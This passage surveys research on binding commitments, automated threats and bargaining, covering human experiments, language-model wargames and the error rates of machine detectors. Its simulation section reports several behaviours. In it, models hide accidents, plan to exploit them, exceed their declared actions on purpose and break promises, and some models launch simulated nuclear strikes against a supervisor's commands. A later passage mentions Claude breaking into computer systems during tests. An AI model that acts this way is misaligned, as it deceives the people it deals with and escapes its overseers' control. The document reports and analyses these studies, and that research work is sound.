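Agents could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and choosing an outcome from the overlap. They show that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, each agent can be sure of at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, where neither side could do better without hurting the other. An agent can safely offer this much because doing so doesn't reward the other side for holding out.

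The value of this guarantee depends on the dispute. In the earlier game of chicken, the lowest efficient payoff is the −1 of a driver who swerves alone, so two drivers who would have crashed lose no more than 1 each instead of 10. But when two sides divide a prize of 100, one efficient outcome leaves a side with nothing, so the guaranteed payoff is zero, the same as in a deadlock. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their assumptions can't guarantee anything better in general.

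The theory assumes that agents can read each other's code exactly, submit their programs at the same time and know each other's payoffs. It therefore doesn't yet cover the 65% dispute, where only B knows what it would lose by fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that it could be extended to such cases.

### Harsher demands and early commitments

Making a clash less damaging may encourage each side to risk one. In the earlier game, each side could commit to demanding 80 out of 100. Each did so 60% of the time, they clashed 36% of the time, and each expected to get 32. Suppose a remedy leaves each side with 15 after a clash instead of nothing. If their behaviour stayed the same, each would expect about 37. But because committing is now less dangerous, each side commits 86% of the time in the new equilibrium, and they clash 73% of the time. Each then expects only 24, which is less than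 before the remedy.

This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk wants agents to make the same demands whether or not the other side accepts a fallback. Even that may not be enough. An agent might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept the fallback, when it would have demanded only 50% from an opponent it knew would refuse. This policy meets the requirement, but opponents who refuse the fallback still face a higher demand, and a real conflict if they reject that demand.

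The Center on Long-Term Risk also notes that the programs DiGiovanni and colleagues designed offer their fallback to any program of the right general type, including one that bargains more aggressively because it has little to lose. Offering the fallback only to programs that show restraint would probably fix this weakness, but nobody has yet confirmed this formally.

A simpler remedy would be for an agent to promise to drop its 60% demand if it verifies that the other side has made an incompatible one. But an opponent who knew about the promise could demand more and wait for the agent to yield, so the agent may decide against it. A fallback limited to the guaranteed minimum avoids this problem because it gives an opponent no more than full surrender would.

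These remedies have to be in place before cruder commitments rule them out. This matters especially for surrogate goals, because an owner who plans to install one later could make reckless demands now, knowing that the resulting threats will target something worthless. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, but then it could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war killed the people in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests allowing surrogate goals without approval when no human can be reached. A surrogate goal also comes too late if the state has already installed a battery that nobody can reprogram, because the battery will keep firing at boats even if the neighbour's agent learns to care about a file.

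## Experiments with people: are binding threats believed, and do they clash?

Most of the models so far assume that people respond to a binding threat by comparing their expected losses, and that anyone who can bind themselves will demand as much as the commitment lets them get. Experimenters have tested both assumptions on people, mostly with imaginary crises or small sums of money.

### A nuclear threat with and without a human in charge

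Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would have the final say, and that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

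In September 2023, 800 adults took part. Those who read about the automated system rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher on average. The share who strongly opposed crossing it rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and to some respondents' suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

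Schwartz and Horowitz ran a second survey, of about 1,060 adults, in February 2024. Because a real system might include an override, they dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision. In October 2024 they used the same weaker wording in a survey of 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both versions of the threat in random order. The table shows how automation changed the answers, compared with a nuclear threat under human control.

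| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 adults, strong wording | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, weaker wording | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs, weaker wording | No significant change | About 9 points lower | No significant change |

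Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In a later article for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they write more simply that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first survey clearly found both effects. Among the MPs, support for crossing the line fell by about ten people.

The small number of MPs probably doesn't explain why automation left their belief in the threat unchanged. According to the preprint of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), the MPs also rated a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. They found the automated threat only about 4.5 points more credible than this warning, a statistically significant difference, so a 12-point effect should have been easy to detect. MPs may have had more faith than the public in nuclear deterrence, although few are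 experts on it.

### Why people backed away

In the 2023 survey, automating the threat made people less willing to cross the line, but greater perceived credibility accounted for just over a quarter of that effect. The MPs were also less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they found it no more credible than the non-automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, because it was unfamiliar and nobody could reason with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to a machine.

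The answers are also hard to reconcile with the battery model, in which the neighbour responds to the *extra* risk of crossing the line. MPs put the chance of nuclear use under the human-controlled threat at 38.5% if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of mistaken use if it didn't at 26.3%. Crossing therefore added about 12 percentage points of risk. The figures for the automated threat were 39.1% and 28.2%, so crossing added about 11 points. By this measure, automation should have made the threat slightly less effective. In the 2023 survey, too, the perceived risk of a mistake rose by at least as much as the perceived risk of deliberate defiance.

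Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to back down. That makes sense only if backing down ends the crisis and gets the machine switched off, because otherwise the target faces the same risk of an accident whether or not it complies. Respondents may have assumed that the machine would be switched off, or reacted to the general danger without working out how much of it they could avoid by backing down.

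If real governments react the same way, false positives may weaken a threat less than the battery model predicts, at least while the threat is new. The threat would still be mistakenly carried out just as often. The MPs also did not expect automation to cause more accidents, which is bad news because politicians who think this have less reason to hesitate before adopting such a system.

The surveys found little sign that automation would provoke a backlash. Compared with a nuclear threat under human control, an automated one did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat from Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. But any explicit nuclear threat pushed these attitudes close to their limits, which left little room for automation to increase them further.

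Respondents were answering a questionnaire, with no real weapons at stake. They also knew that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether such a claim was a bluff. A threatener might try to prove the claim with a demonstration. The surveys suggest that the owner of a weapon could gain by removing human control, which is the temptation that worries Hammond and colleagues. They provide much less evidence about how an AI system would respond if it were the target.

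The weaker wording left open the possibility that someone could stop the launch, and the public still found the automated threat more credible. But this is only weak evidence about overrides. Respondents also read that the response would be "completely automated", so most probably didn't imagine an officer with a veto. A survey that described such an officer would be a better test.

### Irrevocable demands over twelve euros

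People can make irrevocable commitments in a laboratory, although the stakes are small. Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Jena and had each pair divide 12 euros. In the basic version, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder states the least she will accept. If the offer is below that minimum, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing.

In a second version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share. In a third, both players could do so at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Both then saw the commitments, which neither could withdraw. Each student played 16 rounds, always in the same role and with a new partner each time.

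If both players care only about money, the responder in the ultimatum game should accept anything, so the proposer should keep all 12 euros. A responder who can bind herself should demand 10, because that leaves the proposer with the same 2 euros he would get if the deal failed. The prediction is the same when both can commit, because the proposer should then stay flexible. He makes the final offer and can already keep whatever the responder hasn't claimed, so committing himself could only cause a clash.

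The students behaved quite differently, with responders' commitments averaging about 6.4 euros and none of them committing to 10. When both players could commit, proposers did so too, and by the last rounds almost everyone on both sides claimed 5 or 6. Nearly every pair then reached a deal, while some pairs in the ultimatum game still failed to agree. Compared with the ultimatum game, the agreement rate by the end was about 21 percentage points higher when only the responder could commit and about 26 points higher when both could.

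Responders who could commit earned about 1.24 euros more over all rounds than responders in the ultimatum game, and over 2 euros more in the last round. By then proposers were no worse off, because fewer failed deals made up for their smaller shares.

Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a taste for fairness, though the obvious explanation, can't be the only one. A proposer in the ultimatum game is in almost the same position as a responder who can commit first, and should be just as drawn to an equal split. Yet proposers demanded much more than those responders did, and their demands grew over the rounds. Seven proposers asked for 10 euros or more, a total of 39 times.

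Chlaß and Miettinen think people also care about how much choice they leave each other. In their view, a responder who commits to demanding half still leaves the proposer a good outcome to choose, and the proposer repays this restraint with a fair offer. The students' answers to a questionnaire on moral reasoning gave this idea some support.

An AI agent built only to maximize its owner's payoff would not have these human motives. Where those motives produced the calm outcome, such an agent might behave more like the selfish player in the theory and demand 10.

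### Why this isn't yet a test of the worst case

Theory predicted that selfish players in this experiment would reach a lopsided deal rather than clash. Commitments cost nothing and always held, and one player had no reason to make one. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the 81% risk of a clash arises because each attempt to commit costs a little and might fail. The students' success at avoiding clashes therefore doesn't refute that model.

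The students also had practice. When both could commit, agreement became roughly two percentage points more likely with each round, which adds up to a large improvement over 16 rounds. Because they always met strangers, they were learning what people in general would claim rather than building trust with a particular partner. Two agents with irrevocable weapons might get only one round, which would leave them no chance to learn this way.

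The equal split of 6 euros each was also easy to find, although another division could have seemed fair. The proposer was sure of 2 euros anyway, so the players could have split only the 10 euros at stake, giving the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A proposer committed to 7 would clash with a responder committed to 6, much like the two AI systems with different standards of fairness. The students mostly settled on the simpler equal split, but parties to a dispute over territory or computing power may have no such obvious number.

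The students knew what they were dividing and what each side would get if the deal failed. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, instead tested a model in which two parties negotiate over paying for something that benefits both, and each knows only its own cost of contributing. According to the model, agreement is less likely if one party commits in advance, for much the same reason that A's demand for 65% of a prize sometimes started a fight.

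When Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for motives other than money, the effect of commitment was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that ordinary human motives weaken the effect, though it doesn't show that commitment was harmless. The result is therefore some reason to expect more failed negotiations among agents that lack these motives.

AI agents will often bargain on behalf of someone else, and researchers have studied human delegates doing the same. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy on the ultimatum game, in which a player could send a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Sending a delegate helped whichever player did so. The design didn't allow for the main danger, a clash between simultaneous commitments, so the experiment shows only the benefit of a visibly committed delegate.

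### Choosing how tightly to be bound

People who can choose how strongly to commit themselves often leave themselves able to back out. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let the responder in an ultimatum game announce a minimum acceptable offer and choose a penalty for accepting less. The proposer saw both numbers before making an offer.

Suppose the responder announces a minimum of 6 and a penalty of 4. If the proposer offers 5, she can accept, pay the penalty and keep 1, whereas rejecting would leave her with nothing. Her real limit is therefore about 4, and a proposer who works this out can ignore the announced 6. With a penalty of 6 or more, she would lose by accepting any offer below 6, so the announcement is fully credible.

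Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give way and offer more when responders did so. The rest made weaker commitments. Women, and people who disliked unequal outcomes, were significantly more likely to commit only partially.

To test whether responders kept a way out because they feared a clash, Chen and colleagues told some of them the least that their proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the results, this information made no difference to how responders committed themselves, so the danger of incompatible demands doesn't seem to have made them cautious.

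The experiment shows that a way out can have a drawback, because a target who knows the exact penalty can work out how far to push. It is less informative about overrides that work only after a false alarm, because the responders' penalty applied equally to every low offer and they had no errors to guard against. The experiment also doesn't show that AI agents would commit as loosely as people do, since an owner who had seen these results might well instruct an agent to choose the highest penalty available.

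### Pretending to be unable to give way

Abreu and Gul's model of bargaining predicts that flexible people will imitate stubborn ones. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this by including some players who never lowered their demands. The other players did copy those demands, but they made aggressive demands more often and had longer disputes than the model predicts.

This differs from the twelve-euro experiment, where there was little conflict. One likely reason is that the stubborn players gave everyone else an example to copy and an excuse to make unequal demands. The students in Jena had no such example, and they could see who had really committed.

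Pretending to be stubborn is less attractive when the other side has an alternative better than the share a stubborn opponent would leave them, because it just drives them away. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*, found that people imitated stubborn players less when such alternatives existed. A buyer facing a stubborn AI sales agent may be able to go elsewhere, but the neighbour of a state with a coastal battery can't.

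### When moves go wrong by chance

None of the bargaining experiments included errors, but *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added them to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 384 participants at Harvard. In the version most favourable to cooperation, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 8. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average.

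In the main version, a computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move. They saw their partner's move after any reversal, but not whether the partner had intended it.

If a partner always means to cooperate, there is a 66% chance that at least one of her moves over eight rounds comes out as a defection, but only about a 10% chance that two in a row do. A player who retaliates after the first defection will therefore often punish someone who meant no harm. Waiting for two in a row before retaliating makes this mistake rare.

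Most players seem to have understood this. In the games where cooperation could benefit them, they cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after a partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, players did so only 13% to 42% of the time. Few players used tit for tat. The most common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three bad rounds, and some of these then gave the partner another chance.

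The strategies that earned the most in these games were lenient in this way, and many were also forgiving. Players who always defected did poorly against such partners. But when cooperating still lost a player 2 points and gave the partner only 3, constant defection was the most common strategy and earned the most, so leniency helps only when enough players cooperate.

It also didn't remove all the damage. In the version most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

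Unlike the moderation in the twelve-euro game, this leniency doesn't seem to depend on kindness. Fudenberg and colleagues had the participants divide money with a stranger and answer questions about their motives. Where cooperation paid well, generosity was not a key factor in who cooperated or which strategy they used. A purely self-interested AI agent might therefore arrive at a similar rule. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the result, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

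However, the players could change their minds in every round. If an agent is irrevocably bound to a lenient rule, anyone who knows the rule can exploit the agent. Some of the Harvard players tried to exploit leniency even without seeing anyone's rule. They reported defecting at the start to profit from a lenient partner, or cooperating once and then defecting in the hope that the defection would look like an error.

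The errors were also easier to recover from than a misread radar track because, as in Wu and Axelrod's study, players knew when they had made an accidental move. A partner's defection left a cooperating player only 8 points (about 27 cents) worse off, so that player could wait to see whether it happened again, but a state that believes it has detected a nuclear launch may not be able to wait.

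## Simulations with language models: how they handle accidents, threats and backing down

An owner who automates a threat may also want a language model to handle the crisis around it. The Harvard students often let a first defection pass in case it was an error. A model would need some of that leniency to keep a misread signal from growing into a conflict.

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated nuclear crisis with accidents built into the rules. In each of 21 games, totalling 329 turns, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

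Each turn, both sides assess the crisis in writing and predict the opponent's next action. Each side then declares an intended action and privately chooses its real one, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that takes the harsher action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game.

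Once a side goes as far as announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons, each of its acts has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of going wrong by accident, depending on how high the model itself has rated the risk of miscalculation. When an accident happens, the game replaces the chosen act with one that is one to three steps harsher. The side responsible learns that it was an accident, but the opponent sees only the act.

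The models in these games could back out of any commitment. A model that had threatened a strike could pull its forces back on the next turn, so the games show how models tend to behave when they are free to stop. Only the accidents resembled a committed agent's mistakes, because the rules provided no way to undo an accident.

### Accidents that nobody disclosed

The games produced 46 accidents, roughly one for every six or seven nuclear-level acts. Of the 21 games, 18 (86%) had at least one accident.

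GPT-5.2 twice launched an all-out nuclear attack on Gemini, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, three steps below, which only the largest possible accident could have escalated to all-out war.

Some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the rest of the evidence suggests an accident. In the second game, the model's explanation of its move refers to strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which fits the lesser option it had declared to its opponent. GPT-5.2 had therefore intended to do what it declared, although the game recorded a far more severe action. In the first game, the model was trying to stop just short of war, but a last warning is so close to the attack it threatens that a single accident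 was enough to start the war.

Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Both sides in that game had been briefed that the other was about to strike first, so the briefing was not evidence of what either was planning. Gemini attacked on the fourth turn, after its opponent had declared a final nuclear warning three times in a row. Claude received the same briefing in a different game. It noted significant gaps in the intelligence, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

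None of the models ever told its opponent about an accident, although they made public statements every turn and the game prompted them to consider disclosing accidents. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, which it called a "madman" window. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its territorial gains, and Claude thought that an accident might disguise a deliberate nuclear move.

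Staying silent may have been sensible. Calling an attack an accident carries no penalty, so a deliberate aggressor would do it too, and Fearon's argument about such announcements suggests that the opponent would have ignored the claim. No model tried making it, so these games can't show whether it would have worked.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances.

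That judgment seems too harsh, partly because the game encouraged the mistake. It kept a list, headed "significant past deceptions", of nuclear-level acts that had gone far beyond what a side had declared, including accidental ones. Each entry could influence the opponent for ten turns or more.

Claude also exceeded its declarations on purpose. It went beyond them in 60% to 70% of its more serious nuclear acts, while accidents should have affected at most 15%. Even if every accident is included in that 60% to 70%, about three-quarters or more of the acts that exceeded its declarations were deliberate. An opponent who assumed that such an act was deliberate would usually have been right. Opponents would have had more reason to suspect an accident from a model that normally did what it declared.

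### Threats that rarely made anyone step down

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level acts, from announcements to strikes, after which the opponent had another turn. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. For tactical nuclear strikes or worse, the main text gives a rate of 18%, but a table in the appendix shows 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats, or 27%, which is about the same as the rate for nuclear-level acts overall.

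Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. But he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after turns without such threats, so it is hard to tell how much difference the threats made. He also counts a threat as a failure if the opponent held steady, even if the opponent would have escalated further without it. In the coastal battery example, a neighbour that stayed behind the line would count as undeterred.

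In about 650 choices, no model used any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which models did 45 times. When models de-escalated, they reduced the violence without offering the other side anything.

The rules gave the models reasons to behave this way. The harsher act gained territory, and several briefings warned that backing down would lose allies or embolden rivals. But a symbolic gesture ranks just below a return to the starting positions, so the scoring doesn't fully explain why no model ever made one.

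Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond announcements about nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence because each pair played only one game, but it suggests that the effect of credibility depends on whether a side is expected to attack or to hold back.

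GPT-5.2's restraint also depended on whether the game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models, and the median of its most escalatory act in each game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and the median rose past threatening cities with nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, but he can't verify this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

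The change surprised opponents. Just before an accident turned GPT-5.2's tactical strikes into an all-out attack, Gemini predicted a conventional response, noting that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. That prediction would have been wrong even without the accident. GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats had made a serious one easier to dismiss.

### How much depends on the prompt

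GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, but in another test it recommended a nuclear launch in all 90 of its English runs, including 30 in which the country it was advising was already winning comfortably. For that test, described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a fictional contest. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation.

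Touchent presented the task as an academic game and did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt. He then translated the prompt into other languages. The table gives the percentage of runs in which four of the models launched with the English prompt and with the Japanese prompt.

| Model | Own side losing | Sides level | Own side winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
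| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Japanese prompts made some models more restrained, but prompts in other languages could make them less so. French and Portuguese prompts raised Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate from 53% to 100% when its side was already winning.

Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the winning side launched 93% of the time when the model had to reason in English and 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. The English prompt had produced launches 40% of the time without a language instruction, so telling the model to write its analysis in English more than doubled the rate. Even an opponent who has tested a model at length may not be able to predict what it will do without knowing the owner's exact prompt.

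Repeating a question can change the answer too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

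Jensen and colleagues asked language models each question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers were the same on just 43% of the escalation prompts. A threat from such a model would be something like Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, except that nobody has chosen the odds or told the other side what they are.

Prompts and settings can also reduce escalation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play eight nations over 14 simulated days, and found sudden escalation that in rare cases became nuclear. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated one version of this wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the randomness setting cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and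 eliminated nuclear acts, which had numbered about six across ten runs.

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict these models are premature because such simple remedies work. But they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so the prompt might have prevented needless fights or made the nations easier to coerce.

Instructions may also fail at critical moments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes 2025 tests on 12 models, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. An officer who can only tell a model to stop may therefore be unable to override it, and would need a switch that works regardless of what the model does.

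### Recovering from errors in repeated games

Language models can play noisily even when the experiment adds no noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matches each ten-round game to the simple strategy that the model's play most resembles. Depending on the model, play departed from that strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds. The Harvard experiment's error rate of one move in eight (12.5%) falls within this range.

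If the departures are independent, a model at the low end would follow its strategy for a whole game 47% of the time, and one at the high end only 9%. Some departures may be deliberate, since a simple strategy is only a rough description of what a model does. A partner would find it hard to tell deliberate departures from errors, and one bound to permanent retaliation would punish both.

In one experiment, a model returned to cooperation after its opponent defected once. In the game used in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each player chooses a number, and profits are calculated as they would be for two firms sharing a market. Both players earn more if they both choose 3.75 than if they both choose the competitive level of 5. In round 6, the experimenters made the opponent choose 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat a partner who has chosen 3.75. The model chose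 5. In round 7, they made the opponent drop to 2.5, and the model returned to 3.75.

The opponent's drop to 2.5 worked as an apology that lowered its own score. Against a partner at 3.75, that move earns about 22 points, compared with 28 for cooperating and 32 for cheating again. An opponent that meant to keep cheating would have little reason to accept that loss. Payne's eight conciliatory options could have served the same purpose after an accident, and would have been more convincing than a statement that gave up nothing, but no model used them.

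Words alone are a weak sign of what a model will do. *From Apology to Action* (2026) lets models apologize after both players have defected in a prisoner's dilemma, then examines whether they cooperate. It treats the apology and the next move separately because a model may say it is apologizing to "repair trust" and still defect.

### Promises and binding devices

Models' promises are also unreliable. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracks how often models break their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games. A Llama model broke about 10% of its commitments in a game about sharing a common resource, but 99% in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. A partner who learned to trust it in the first game would have been misled in the second.

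With experience, models sometimes broke fewer commitments. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the GPT and Claude models broke nearly all their commitments in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. They may have become more cooperative or just stopped making promises they weren't going to keep.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises for their own benefit in games played only once. The experimenters wrote the promises so every model faced the same temptations. A model might keep a promise more often if it had made the promise itself.

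If promises are unreliable, similarity between agents might still help them avoid a clash. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses chicken with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose each driver thinks there is a probability b that the other will choose the same odds of going straight. Under the paper's definition of equilibrium, each then goes straight with probability

(1 − b) / (10(1 + b)).

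When b is zero, each driver's chance of going straight is the usual one in ten. When b is one half, that chance falls to one in thirty, and crashes fall from one game in 100 to one in 900. Theory predicts these rates for such drivers, but real models may behave differently.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a device that actually binds its users. Their agents were simpler programs than language models and learned each game by trial and error. Each agent proposes an action, sees what the others have proposed and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. Otherwise, all the agents remain free to act as they like.

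With this device, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In several harder games, agents using it learned faster and earned more than agents trained with other methods. The device also prevents incompatible commitments, because agents are bound only after they see and accept what the others propose. This requirement makes the device useless for threats, since the target would refuse to commit. The result supports Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that devices requiring everyone's consent may favour cooperation over coercion.

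The experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to irrevocability because any attack ends the game. Each period, two models choose whether to attack or do nothing. A player does best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while doing nothing. Adding Payne's accident rule to this game would show how cautious models are when they have no later turn to repair an error.

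### Do models recommend irreversible commitments?

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test this more directly. It wants to know when models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It will also look for models that commit in a high-stakes situation without first learning about the alternatives, even though they have the time and tools to do so.

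The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. Later versions would use richer simulations, including Payne's. The code for Payne's simulation is public, so researchers could add a move that locks in a future response, which its players never had.

This work is at an early stage. The Center's agenda mentions a preliminary example but gives no failure rates. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to build on the first attempts and which failures should count as unambiguous. The Center has found informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. An owner who asks such a model whether to lock in a demand may therefore not hear about the safer options.

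The Center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well the results will apply to future systems. The same uncertainty affects all of these studies, and newer models have already replaced the three that Payne tested. The Center also warns that training models to avoid hasty commitments could make them too slow to adopt useful ones, such as an agreement to accept the result of a simulated war.

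## Tests of machine detectors: how often a trained system sees a trigger that is not there

Payne's models had accurate information about what their opponent had done, if not why. An automated threat also needs a detector to establish whether its trigger has occurred, and that detector may be a trained model.

Suppose the coastal battery gets a camera. A model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like a crossing, and the battery fires if the score passes a threshold, say 0.95. The model learned what a crossing looks like from labelled examples rather than a written definition, by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores matched the labels. A language model can do the same job with more kinds of input, such as radio messages and intelligence reports. Raising the threshold doesn't help much if the model gives a harmless fishing boat a score of 0.99.

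### Right most of the time

General-purpose models are now very good at easy questions, but not perfectly reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across each family of close variants. All five got every family right at least once in four tries, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so every time.

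One wrong answer in about 30 is a nuisance to a person asking a chatbot about mugs. A detector that runs continuously has far more chances to make an error, and one error is enough to trigger an irrevocable threat. If errors are independent, a system that is 97% accurate has an even chance of making a mistake within 23 checks. If it checks once a minute, it makes about 43 mistakes a day. The earlier standard for the battery was one misreading in 52 million checks.

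This comparison probably overstates how often a detector would raise a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had answered wrongly, and a detector built for a single job should do better at it than a general model. Some of its errors would also be misses rather than false alarms. But even a detector that made errors a thousand times less often would still make about 16 a year.

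Having the system look again guards against random errors, but not against a picture that it misreads every time. If errors were independent, all three readings would be wrong in only one of every 37,000 sets of three. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. A battery that watches the sea through a camera depends on reading pictures, the weaker of the two skills.

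Some apparent errors of perception are caused by ambiguous questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks, reports many such cases in its pilot and describes rewriting the questions until independent annotators read them the same way. A trigger's wording needs the same revision. If two careful people would disagree about whether a boat with only its bow over the line has crossed it, the model has no right answer to learn, however much it is trained.

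### Learning to recognize something that has never happened

The battery's designers may have thousands of pictures of empty sea and none of a real crossing. They can stage crossings with their own boats or generate them on a computer, but the model then learns what these substitutes look like. For example, it might recognize the navy's exercise area and raise the alarm whenever a boat sails there.

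Testing is also slow. To be 95% confident that false executions happen less than once a century, the designers would need about 300 years of operation without one. A hundred batteries could complete that in three years, if they all operated in conditions similar to those the real one will face. This test would not measure how well the model detects a real crossing.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how many false leads a search for a rare event can produce. In it, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. An automatic first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The whole search found four incidents comprising seven runs, or about one run for every 1.3 million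 flags.

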